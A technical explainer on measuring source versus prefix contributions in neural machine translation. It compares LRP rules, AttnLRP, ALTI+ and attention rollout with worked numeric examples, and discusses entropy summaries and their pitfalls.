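3. At each decoder layer, collect the relevance that leaks to the encoder. It leaks because cross-attention uses the encoder's final vectors as inputs.
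4. Pass the collected relevance down through the encoder's layers to the source tokens.
5. Add up the relevances of all the neurons in each token's input vector. The sum is the token's contribution.

The total relevance equals the logit, which could be 8 for one word and 15 for another. Because LRP conserves the total, Voita and colleagues can treat every logit as 1 and read the contributions as shares of the total.

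The source total in the "sleeping" row of the invented matrix is 0.62. Suppose that the decoder has three layers and that the top one passes a relevance of 0.30 to the encoder, the middle one 0.20 and the bottom one 0.12, which add up to that total. The relevance left in the decoder falls from 1 to 0.70, then 0.50, then 0.38, and the final 0.38 goes to the prefix tokens.

LRP then divides the 0.62 among the source tokens by passing it back through the encoder. Because self-attention mixes information between positions, relevance that arrives at the end marker's position may ultimately be assigned to "schläft".

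When the prefix comes from a human translation, the model's top-scoring token, whose score LRP passes backwards, may differ from the next token in the translation. If the human wrote "Anna does" but the model scores "is" highest after "Anna", the second row shows the contributions to "is".

### Operations that are not weighted sums

The αβ-rule works for any neuron that applies an increasing function to a sum of terms, one per input. The function has one input and one output, so all the relevance of its output passes to its input. A softmax does not have this form, because each of its outputs depends on all the inputs together. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, does not have it either.

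For these operations, Voita and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function with a straight line. If f is the operation and n is its number of inputs, the contribution of input i is

zᵢⱼ = f(x̂)/n + (∂f/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)

where x̂ is a reference point and the derivative is taken at the real input x. They choose the zero vector as the reference. The first term is then the output for an all-zero input, divided equally among the inputs, and the second is input × gradient for this one operation. The resulting contributions go into the αβ-rule like any others.

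A softmax over two attention scores, 2 and 0, gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. To explain the first weight, we start with a constant term, the softmax of two zeros, which is 0.5, and split it equally, so each score gets 0.25. The derivative of the first weight with respect to the first score is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, and multiplying it by 2 adds 0.21. The second score is zero, so it adds nothing. The contributions are 0.46 and 0.25, or about 65% and 35% of the total. The second score gets more than a third of the relevance even though it didn't raise the weight, because we split the constant term equally regardless of each score's effect.

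Voita and colleagues also apply the expansion to residual connections. A residual connection adds two numbers, so each number is its own contribution. If a neuron receives 0.6 through the bypass and 0.2 from attention, the bypass gets 75% of the neuron's relevance and attention gets 25%.

### What conservation does not guarantee

Conserving the total relevance lets us read the scores as proportions, but it doesn't guarantee that they are faithful to the model. Four of the five rules in the table conserve the total, yet they give each input different scores. A source total of 0.62 therefore depends on both the model and the chosen rule, and another rule that conserves relevance could give a different total.

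Setting α = 1 and β = 0 discards negative contributions, which can shift the measured balance between source and prefix. Suppose a decoder neuron receives 0.6 through the bypass and −0.5 from cross-attention. The source has cut the neuron's value from 0.6 to 0.1, but the rule gives all the relevance to the bypass, which mainly carries the prefix. When the prefix's contribution is the negative one, the rule can instead overstate the source's influence.

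The rule also has a problem with neurons whose values are negative. If inputs of −0.5 and +0.2 add up to −0.3, it assigns all the relevance to the +0.2, although the −0.5 made the sum negative. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) says that deep Taylor decomposition, the theory usually given for the rule, applies it to layers whose inputs cannot be negative. Such layers are common in image classifiers, which often set negative values to zero, but the vectors in a Transformer contain both positive and negative numbers.

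Voita and colleagues rejected α = β = ½ because the heatmaps it produced in preliminary experiments did not seem reasonable. Later heatmaps are therefore weaker evidence for the method, since it was chosen partly because its heatmaps looked reasonable. The decision was probably right, and the one-neuron example supports it independently of the heatmaps, because equal weights can let a tiny negative contribution receive half the relevance. But this argument rules out only one setting, and does not show that ignoring negative contributions is correct.

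The rule may also lose information in deep networks. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) analyses the case of α = 1 and β = 0, in which each layer's redistribution is a matrix with no negative entries. Under certain conditions, the product of many such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix produces the same pattern of scores from any starting point, up to scale, so the input scores would hardly depend on which output token they explain. The proof does not show how strong this effect is in a translation Transformer, where residual connections let much of the relevance bypass the mixing. One could check by computing the scores for both "is" and "does" after "Anna". If the two sets of scores were nearly identical, that would suggest the rule is losing information.

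*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, a later paper, complicates this criticism. It describes the shared principle of such rules as filtering out negative values. It finds that the explanations change little when the network's parameters are replaced with random ones, which is worrying for a method meant to describe what the network learned. But it also finds the explanations reliable when they are tested by covering up parts of the input.

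### The corrected code

The original paper appeared as a preprint in October 2020 and at the ACL conference in 2021. Wenxu Li then found an error in the first release of the LRP code, and Voita and colleagues corrected it and updated the preprint. The project's code page, *Analyzing Source and Target Contribution to NMT Predictions*, recommends the updated arXiv version because its results are more accurate. That is the version to cite, both for the numbers and for broader findings such as greater reliance on the source in models trained on more data. Anyone reusing the method also needs the corrected code.

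The episode is another reason for caution about visual inspection, because the first results looked plausible enough to be published despite the error.

### Newer rules for Transformers

Most later work on LRP for Transformers changes how the method handles attention and normalisation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies these two components as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. An attention head then computes an ordinary weighted sum of value vectors, and all the relevance goes to the values. This avoids the softmax, but assigns no relevance to the queries and keys that determined where the model attended. CP-LRP also treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, so each neuron's relevance passes through the division unchanged.

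*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps this treatment of normalisation but also sends relevance through the attention weights. It makes two main changes to the earlier rules, the first of which concerns the product of attention weights and values. A rule for weighted sums can treat the value as fixed and give all the relevance to the weight, or treat the weight as fixed and give it all to the value. Applying the rule both ways counts the relevance twice, so AttnLRP gives half to each factor.

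Achtibat and colleagues argue that the rules of Voita and colleagues double the relevance in this way. Voita and colleagues state that the total relevance over all tokens stays equal to the prediction. They describe everything in attention except the softmax as linear, and give no separate rule for products of two varying factors. If the doubling occurs, rescaling each row to sum to 1 would hide it without correcting it, because relevance that passed through more attention products would have doubled more often, and the paths to the source and the prefix contain different numbers of these products.

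The second change concerns the constant term of the softmax, which is the 0.5 in the example above. AttnLRP lets this term keep its share of the relevance and does not divide it among the inputs. If sᵢ is the softmax output for input xᵢ, and Rᵢ is the relevance that reaches that output, the relevance of the input is

xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

An input of zero gets zero relevance. Under the older rule it could get a substantial share, such as the 35% in the example, and the next step down would then divide that share among contributions that sum to zero. Achtibat and colleagues show the effect on LLaMA 2, a decoder-only model, answering a question about Mount Everest. Relevances stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP, but dividing the constant term equally produced relevances as large as about 10¹⁵ in magnitude.

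This demonstration combined the older softmax rule with AttnLRP's rules for everything else, so it doesn't directly test the 2021 method. AttnLRP's rules include the ε-rule, whose shares can become enormous when contributions cancel. The 2021 method uses α = 1 and β = 0, which means that only positive contributions enter the denominator and each share lies between 0 and 1, as long as at least one contribution is positive. Achtibat and colleagues left the 2021 method out of their main comparison because they saw numerical instabilities with it in preliminary experiments, and they published no scores for it.

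| Operation | Voita and colleagues | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Taylor expansion, constant term divided equally | No relevance passes through | Taylor expansion, constant term keeps its share |
| Attention weights × values | αβ-rule | All to the values | Half to each factor |
| Normalisation | Taylor expansion | Passes straight through | Passes straight through |
| Negative scores | No | Yes | Yes |

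Among the methods compared, AttnLRP performed best on language models. One test replaced input tokens in order of relevance, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and measured the difference in how the prediction declined between the two orders. On next-word prediction with LLaMA 2, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and integrated gradients 4.05, where random scores would give about zero. Another test used Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model like most of those in translation research, and checked whether the highest-scoring token was in the answer to a question. AttnLRP's advantage was much smaller here, with 94% of cases against 91% for CP-LRP. None of these tests involved translation.

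*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports problems with AttnLRP, including that its scores depend partly on how a programmer arranged the calculation. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, splitting the relevance equally at each multiplication gives the numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the result by 24 in both cases.

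They also compared both methods with deletion on BERT models that classify film reviews. On short texts, the correlation with deletion scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. These results mean that the ranking of the two methods depends on the test. They do not prove that CP-LRP is more faithful, because deletion is an imperfect reference that underrates redundant tokens.

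The signs of the scores may matter more than this ranking for measuring source reliance. CP-LRP and AttnLRP can both give negative scores, which preserve evidence against a word, whereas the 2021 method discards that evidence. But as with integrated gradients, negative scores can push one side's share above 100%, and entropy can only be computed from non-negative shares. A researcher who switches to the newer rules therefore has to decide how to handle the negative scores.

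Earlier LRP methods for Transformers also ignore the relevance of position, which breaks conservation, as Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP*. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair of token and position and gives relevance to both. The original Transformer represents word order by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. To compute a source total in that design, it may be enough to stop at the sum of the two vectors and credit all of its relevance to the token. Many current language models have no such sum, because they apply position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. PA-LRP collects the relevance of position separately in each layer and adds it to the token's score at the end. Bakish and colleagues report that it clearly outperforms AttnLRP on text and images.

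The name "LRP" covers calculations that can give quite different results, and even a variant's name may not fully specify the calculation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of CP-LRP applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward networks. A study that reports source contributions should therefore state the rule it uses for each type of operation.

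Software has made the newer variants easier to use. Achtibat and colleagues maintain LXT, a library that supports LLaMA and many other models but needs rules suited to each model's components. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which is designed to remove that requirement by working on the graph of elementary operations that machine-learning software already records to compute gradients. It goes backwards through this graph, applying a rule to each operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived. The same code can then handle both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, although the result still depends on the rule for each operation.

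## Tracing contributions through the layers with ALTI+

ALTI+ works forwards through the layers, whereas LRP works backwards from the score of a predicted token. ALTI+ estimates the contributions in each layer and multiplies them to produce a contribution matrix that covers both the source and the prefix.

### Writing a block's output as a sum

Kobayashi and colleagues had written the output of one attention head as a sum of weighted vectors, one per position. In a second paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), they extended this to the whole attention block, which consists of the attention heads, the residual connection and layer normalisation. The block's output at position i is

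yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ) + b

where xⱼ is the vector that enters the block at position j, Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the part of the output that comes from it, and b collects the constant terms.

To build Tᵢ(xⱼ), one multiplies each head's transformed version of xⱼ by its attention weight and adds up the results. The residual connection passes xᵢ on unchanged, so xᵢ is added to Tᵢ(xᵢ). Normalisation is harder to split because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum. But for a given sentence this standard deviation is a single number, so dividing each part by it has the same effect as dividing the sum. Subtracting the mean and rescaling each dimension, the other steps of normalisation, can also be done on each part separately.

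The parts and the constant terms add up exactly to the block's output. But the decomposition treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as fixed, even though both depend on the tokens. As in CP-LRP, a token therefore gets credit for the content it supplies but not for its effect on the attention weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured each part's contribution by its length, and compared what a position receives from other positions with what it keeps from its own vector. On average, the other positions contributed only 18.8% of the total in BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa, a similar model. Based on attention weights alone, the figures would have been 97% and 96%. Most of the difference comes from the residual connection, which carries much longer vectors than the attention heads produce.

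### Distance from the output

A vector's length doesn't depend on its direction. Suppose the output is (2, 1), the sum of (3, 1) and (−1, 0). The second part reduces the output's first coordinate from 3 to 2, but it still accounts for about 24% of the sum of the two lengths.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measure how close each part is to the output. Their method is ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each dimension:

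dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

The contribution of position j to position i is then

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

where ‖yᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the output vector.

Take an output of (2, 1) with parts (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5):

- The output's Manhattan length is 2 + 1 = 3.
- The first part is at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which leaves 3 − 1 = 2.
- The second part is at a distance of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which leaves 3 − 2 = 1.
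- Dividing by the total of 3 gives contributions of 2/3 and 1/3.

If a part has zero length, its distance from the output equals the output's length, so its contribution is zero. As with value zeroing, an end-of-sentence marker with a value vector near zero contributes almost nothing. In the earlier example with (3, 1) and (−1, 0), the distances from the output are 1 and 4. The second part is beyond the cut-off, so the first gets the whole contribution.

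Like the LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0, the cut-off discards evidence against the result. It can also give zero credit to a part that points in the same direction as the output. For example, if the output is (2, 1), a part of (4, 2) is at a distance of 3 from it and scores zero, the same as a part of (0, 0).

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for their choice of measure. First, the output vectors of a block tend to point in similar directions, while the directions of the parts vary more, so a part's direction is informative. Second, a few dimensions of Transformer vectors have very large values. These dimensions dominate Euclidean length because it squares every value, which Manhattan distance does not do.

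They tested both choices on text classifiers by removing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. With BERT on short film reviews, the average fall was 0.134 for vector lengths, 0.300 for Euclidean distance and 0.317 for Manhattan distance, so nearly all the improvement came from using distance instead of length. Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance mattered more with RoBERTa on longer reviews, where the figures were 0.133, 0.203 and 0.266. The test has the problems that come with deleting tokens, but the advantage of distance over length is large.

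### Following every path

These contributions describe one layer at a time. In later layers, the vector at "schläft" already mixes information from several tokens, so a contribution from that position comes only partly from "schläft" itself.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) treats the network as a graph. Each position in each layer is a node, and each link is weighted by the share that one position contributes to another in the next layer. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the contribution through that path, and adding these products over all paths from an input token to a later position gives the token's total contribution to that position.

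Suppose there are two tokens and two layers, and each layer's contribution matrix has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The first token can reach the first position of the second layer in two ways. It can stay at position 1 throughout, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or move to position 2 and back, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Its total is 0.68, and the second token's is 0.32. Matrix multiplication performs this sum for all tokens and positions at once:

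R = Cᴸ · Cᴸ⁻¹ · … · C¹

where Cˡ is the contribution matrix of layer l, and L is the number of layers.

Abnar and Zuidema's method, attention rollout, fills the matrices with attention weights averaged over the heads and gives half of each row to the residual connection. ALTI multiplies the matrices in the same way but fills them with its measured contributions. This should be an improvement, since Kobayashi and colleagues' measure shows that a position in BERT keeps over 80% of its own vector on average, far more than the half that rollout assumes.

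Even rollout, the cruder version, can be better than looking at a single layer. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and compared attention scores with the effect of blanking out each word. The average rank correlation with that effect was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients, both correlations were low (0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout).

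### What multiplication does to sharpness

In the two-token example, each layer's matrix has 80% of a row's weight on one token, but the product has only 68% on one token. Six such layers would give a row of about (0.52, 0.48). The rows flatten because each row of a product is a weighted average of the lower matrix's rows, which peak at different tokens.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) reports how quickly the rows become alike in Transformers with 3 to 20 layers, trained to predict people's ages from blood tests and similar data. The measure is half the largest total difference between any two rows, so it is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have no overlap. It fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to about 0.0000015 with 20. If this happened in a translation model, every output token would seem to depend on the source in the same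 way. The rows should become alike more slowly with ALTI, because its matrices usually keep more than half of each row's weight on the token's own position.

Flattening is common but not mathematically guaranteed. If an upper layer has the row (0.5, 0.5) and the layer below has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the product is (0.85, 0.15), which is sharper than the upper row. Biccari and colleagues point out that the rows can converge to a uniform profile, but also to one that places all the weight on a single token.

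The decoder's mask pushes towards the second outcome. The first token can only attend to itself, so whatever reaches its position stays there. If two tokens have the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) in every layer, the second row becomes (0.75, 0.25) after two layers and about (0.98, 0.02) after six. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that masked attention shifts influence towards the first token exponentially with depth. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), rollout puts all the weight on that token at infinite depth, even with residual connections.

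Abnar and Zuidema had already warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. The ALTI+ formulas multiply masked decoder matrices without this correction, so they may overstate the contributions of the first tokens of the prefix. The overstatement is probably smaller than in the example, because real decoders have few layers and strong residual connections.

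### How much of a source token stays in place

ALTI+ first applies ALTI to the encoder. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando and colleagues did this for two models, using 1,000 German–English sentences. In a bilingual model with six encoder layers, 41% of the contribution to a final encoder vector came from the source token at the same position. In M2M, a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers, the figure was above 47%.

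If the direct path were the only one, keeping 41% through six layers would mean keeping about 86% in each. That is close to the BERT and RoBERTa figures, although those came from vector lengths. An earlier gradient-based analysis of an encoder-only model put the token's own contribution at about 10%, even though the token could be identified from its final vector 93% of the time. The higher ALTI figures fit that 93% identification rate better, but the models differ, and a token can be identifiable even if it supplies only a small part of a vector.

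These figures mean that even if the decoder drew on a single encoder position, the ALTI+ contribution matrix would on average give that position's own token less than half of the source's share and spread the rest over other source tokens. Stopping at the encoder's final vectors would give much sharper attributions, but to encoder positions rather than source tokens.

### Splitting each decoder layer between source and prefix

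In a decoder layer, ALTI+ scores the self-attention block as it does in the encoder. The output of the cross-attention block is a sum with one term for each encoder position and one for the residual connection, which carries the result of self-attention.

ALTI+ applies the distance formula to all these parts together. The residual's contribution is the prefix's share in that layer, and the encoder positions get the rest. ALTI+ then divides the prefix's share among the prefix tokens in proportion to their self-attention contributions. If the residual contributes 0.5 and two prefix tokens have self-attention contributions of 0.2 and 0.8, those tokens get 0.1 and 0.4.

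To accumulate these results, let E be the multiplied encoder matrix, Sˡ the contributions of the encoder positions in decoder layer l, and Pˡ the contributions of the prefix positions. The algorithm for the source is:

1. Multiply the encoder's layer matrices to get E.
2. For each decoder layer, compute Sˡ · E. This converts contributions from encoder positions into contributions from source tokens.
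3. Set the source relevance after the first decoder layer to R¹ = S¹ · E.
4. For each later layer, compute Rˡ = Pˡ · Rˡ⁻¹ + Sˡ · E.

The last step adds the source's direct influence on the layer, Sˡ · E, to its indirect influence, Pˡ · Rˡ⁻¹, which comes through decoder positions that had already received source information in lower layers. ALTI+ attributes this indirect influence to the source even when it arrives through the position of a prefix token. The algorithm computes the contributions of the prefix tokens themselves by multiplying the matrices Pᴸ · … · P¹.

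In this invented example, a two-layer decoder has two source tokens and a prefix consisting of a start marker and "Anna", and is about to predict the next word.

| Layer and position | Encoder position 1 | Encoder position 2 | Start marker | "Anna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, start marker | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |
| Layer 1, "Anna" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Layer 2, "Anna" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

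Let E be the product from the earlier example, with the rows (0.68, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.68). In layer 1, the source contributions at the start marker become 0.3 × (0.68, 0.32) + 0.1 × (0.32, 0.68) = (0.236, 0.164). At "Anna" they become (0.164, 0.236). The direct source contributions in layer 2 are (0.196, 0.304). The last step gives

0.1 × (0.236, 0.164) + 0.4 × (0.164, 0.236) + (0.196, 0.304) ≈ (0.285, 0.415)

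The source total is 0.70. The start marker gets 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14 and "Anna" gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which together make up the remaining 0.30.

The source total is higher than the source's share in either layer (0.4 and 0.5) because each layer adds source information to what is already there. The total therefore depends on the number of decoder layers. If every decoder layer took 10% from the source at every position, the source total would be about 0.47 with six layers and 0.72 with twelve. A difference in source total between two models of different depth may be weak evidence of a difference in how they use the source.

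ALTI+ also counts the start marker as part of the prefix, so the source total for the first output token can be below 1. In the invented matrix for "Anna is not sleeping", that total is 1 because the matrix has no column for the marker.

### What ALTI+ leaves out

Ferrando and colleagues leave out the feed-forward network that follows the attention blocks in each layer. These networks hold about two-thirds of a layer's parameters, according to *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023). A feed-forward network processes each position separately, so it can't bring in information from another token. But the vector it receives already mixes information from different tokens, and the network can amplify what came from "nicht" and suppress what came from "schläft".

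To measure this effect, Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide the network's output among the tokens, and compared the contributions before and after the network by rank correlation. The average change, defined as 1 minus the correlation, was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, a decoder-only model. The residual connection and normalisation around the network partly cancelled its effect. Omitting the network may therefore cause limited error on average, but some layers changed much more than others, and neither model was built for translation. Value zeroing, the method of *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, includes the network.

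ALTI+ also leaves out the final softmax. It stops at the decoder's last vector, from which the model computes the probabilities of all candidate words. Its scores are therefore the same for "is" and "does", as attention weights are. They show how the model built that vector, but not why it chose one word over another. ALTI+ can't discount any part of the vector that has little effect on the chosen word's probability, either.

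Multiplying contributions across layers also assumes that every later use of a vector draws on its sources in the same proportions. If 60% of a vector comes from "schläft" and 40% from "nicht", a later attention head might extract only the negation, but ALTI+ would still give "schläft" 60% of the credit.

### ALTI+ compared with LRP

LRP explains the logit of one candidate word, while ALTI+ explains the decoder's last vector, which is used to score all the candidates. A source total of 0.62 is therefore a share of the logit in LRP but a share of contributions to the vector in ALTI+, and the two numbers are not comparable. The LRP rows of Voita and colleagues sum to 1 because relevance is conserved from the prediction down to the input, whereas the ALTI+ rows sum to 1 because ALTI+ rescales the contributions in every block. This rescaling leaves the proportions as they were when no part opposes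 or overshoots the output in any dimension and the constant terms are zero. Otherwise, it redistributes whatever the parts lost.

ALTI+ also needs less computation than LRP in one respect. LRP requires a separate backward calculation for each output token. For a finished translation, ALTI+ gets the vectors for every row of its matrix from a single forward run, because the mask limits each position to its own prefix. But ALTI+ then has to construct one part for every pair of positions in every layer. For a 100-token sentence with vectors of 512 numbers, these parts contain about 5 million numbers per encoder layer, and this total grows with the square of the sentence length.

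ALTI+ is more practical for checking individual translations, including possible hallucinations. LRP is better suited to investigating why the model preferred a particular word, as long as its rules are reliable.

### Using ALTI+ with NLLB-200

Facebook Research adapted the original ALTI+ code for the dense versions of NLLB-200, Meta's translation models for 200 languages. The adaptation is part of the Stopes library and runs from the command line or Python. Its documented setup requires version 0.12.1 of the fairseq toolkit. A project listing on Ecosyste.ms describes fairseq's successor, fairseq2, as a completely new project, so users may need to maintain an older software environment.

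The program takes a source text and a translation, and returns the contribution matrix and the tokens. A second function computes 18 summary measures from the matrix, including the average source contribution. The translation can come from the model or from elsewhere, so users can compare alternative translations of the same source.

The documentation gives an example with a bilingual German–English model. The source sentence is about a very good and varied breakfast buffet, but the model produced the same sentence about friendly and helpful staff that Guerreiro and colleagues reported. The matrix has 9 rows and 21 columns, with one column for each of the 12 source tokens and 9 prefix tokens. The average source contribution was 0.40 for this translation and 0.47 for a correct one. Facebook Research suggests expecting about 0.5 or more, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have flagged the correct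 translation too.

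## Turning scores into a source total and an entropy

The average source contribution of 0.40 in the hotel example summarizes a matrix of 189 entries in one number. This makes translations easy to compare but doesn't show where in the source the contributions fall. The entropy of source contributions gives part of that information. Both summaries are easy to compute, and both depend on choices about averaging, sentence length and special tokens.

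### The formulas

Let Rₜ(xᵢ) be the contribution of source token xᵢ to the prediction at step t. In the notation of Voita and colleagues, the total source contribution is

Rₜ(source) = Σᵢ Rₜ(xᵢ)

If the row sums to 1, the prefix has the rest. Dividing each contribution by the total gives the token's share of the source's influence:

pᵢ = Rₜ(xᵢ) / Rₜ(source)

The entropy at step t is

Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

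A token with a share of zero adds nothing to this sum. The entropy is 0 when one token has a share of 1, and it reaches its maximum of ln S when all S source tokens have equal shares. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats. Base 2 gives it in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that five source tokens contribute 0.42, 0.06, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 to a prediction:

- The total source contribution is 0.60.
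- Dividing by 0.60 gives shares of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05.
- The terms −pᵢ ln pᵢ are about 0.25, 0.23, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.15.
- Their sum is an entropy of about 1.01 nats, against a maximum of ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

Raising e to the power of the entropy turns it into a number of tokens. In the example, e^1.01 is about 2.7, so the influence is as spread out as it would be over 2.7 equally weighted tokens. This number is easier to grasp than nats, but it doesn't show the shape of the distribution, in which one token has 70% of the influence and the other four divide the rest.

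In the invented matrix for "Anna is not sleeping", the entropies are 0.59 for "Anna", 1.30 for "is", 0.68 for "not", 0.70 for "sleeping" and 1.34 for the end marker. The maximum possible is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The average source total over the five rows is 0.68. Leaving out the first row, where the total has to be 1, lowers the average to 0.61. The first row affects the average more in short translations, so it is better to leave it out. Voita and colleagues start their plots of the source total at the second token.

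### What the entropy leaves out

The entropy depends only on the set of shares. It ignores which token has which share, and the rescaling has already removed the size of the source's total contribution. In this table, the first token is the one that the output word translates:

| Case | Contributions of the five source tokens | Source total | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.42, 0.06, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
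| Largest score on an irrelevant token | 0.03, 0.06, 0.06, 0.03, 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| Every score ten times smaller | 0.042, 0.006, 0.006, 0.003, 0.003 | 0.06 | 1.01 |
| Equal scores | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.61 |

The second case could be a mistranslation, and in the third the model has barely used the source. The total is enough to detect the third case, but detecting the second requires the matrix. The entropy is less reliable when the total is very small, because the shares are then ratios of tiny numbers and a small error in one score can change them considerably.

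Voita and colleagues describe a model with lower entropy as more confident in its choice of relevant tokens. This is easy to confuse with confidence in the output word, which people usually measure with the entropy of the probabilities over the vocabulary. A model can draw on the whole sentence and still give one word a high probability, as it might with a full stop, or it can draw on a single ambiguous source word and split the probability between two translations.

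Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of entropy behave differently in practice. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether various internal signals could locate the words that human editors or annotators had marked as wrong. They measured average precision, for which random guessing scores the proportion of wrong tokens. The average entropy of the attention weights was almost useless for finding errors. On translations by mBART-50, a multilingual encoder-decoder model, it scored 0.37, compared with 0.34 for random guessing and 0.46 for the entropy of the output probabilities. On translations by the language model Aya23, the scores were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, in the same order.

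This test covered the prefix as well as the source. For encoder-decoder models, Sarti and colleagues joined the self-attention and cross-attention weights and rescaled them to sum to 1, so the source always receives exactly half of the total. The entropy of LRP or ALTI+ contributions over the source alone might be a better indicator, but the result is a reason not to treat low entropy as a sign that a word is correct.

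### How the attribution method changes the entropy

The entropy also depends on the attribution method. For the neuron in the LRP example, with contributions of +3, +1 and −2, the entropy of the shares is 0.56 with α = 1 and β = 0, and 0.97 with α = β = ½. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses the entropy of attribution shares to measure how complex an explanation is. It takes absolute values first to handle negative scores, which gives an entropy of 1.01 for this neuron. The maximum for three inputs is 1.10, so the same neuron's shares can look fairly concentrated or almost evenly spread.

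Multiplying contributions across layers has a similar effect. In the ALTI+ example with two tokens, each layer's row of (0.8, 0.2) has an entropy of 0.50, while the product's row of (0.68, 0.32) has an entropy of 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.69. A model with more layers may therefore have a higher ALTI+ entropy even if each layer is as selective as those of a shallower model.

Rescaling the contributions can also change the entropy. Applying the min-max scaling of Nourbakhsh and colleagues to the five contributions in the first example, then dividing the results by their sum, gives shares of about 0.87, 0.07, 0.07, 0 and 0. The entropy falls from 1.01 to 0.49, although the tokens' ranking is the same.

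Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared the entropies of eight methods on two translation models, Marian-MT and mBART. Attention weights, value zeroing and layer gradient × activation had lower entropies than the other five, which were all based on gradients at the input. Layer gradient × activation is input × gradient computed at a later layer, here the last encoder layer. Both this method and attention weights score encoder positions rather than the original source tokens, which may partly explain their lower entropies.

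The gradient-based entropies were also higher for mBART, which has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, than for Marian-MT, which has six of each. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that gradients lose sharpness as they pass back through a deeper network. If so, the difference in entropy reflects the method more than how the models translate. Comparing two models requires using the same method for both, but that may not be enough when their depths differ.

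### Averaging over output steps

A translation has one entropy for each output token, and there are two ways to get a single figure. One is to average the step entropies:

(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

where T is the number of output tokens. The other is to average each source token's share over the steps and take the entropy of the result:

H(p̄), with p̄ᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ pᵢ(t)

The first figure shows how widely a typical prediction draws on the source. The second shows how widely the translation as a whole does. The entropy of the average is never lower than the average of the entropies, and the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the steps:

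JS = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

This divergence is zero if every step has the same distribution, and it grows as the steps differ more.

Suppose two translations each have four source tokens and four output steps. In the first, each step has a share of 0.85 for a different source token and 0.05 for each of the others, as in a word-by-word translation. In the second, every step has the shares (0.55, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1).

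| Translation | Average of step entropies | Entropy of the average | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different token at each step | 0.59 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| The same shares at every step | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0 |

The second translation's source contributions are more diffuse at each step but more concentrated overall, so calling them "more concentrated" is true only by the second measure. For "Anna is not sleeping", the average of the step entropies is 0.92 and the entropy of the average is 1.36, so the divergence is 0.44.

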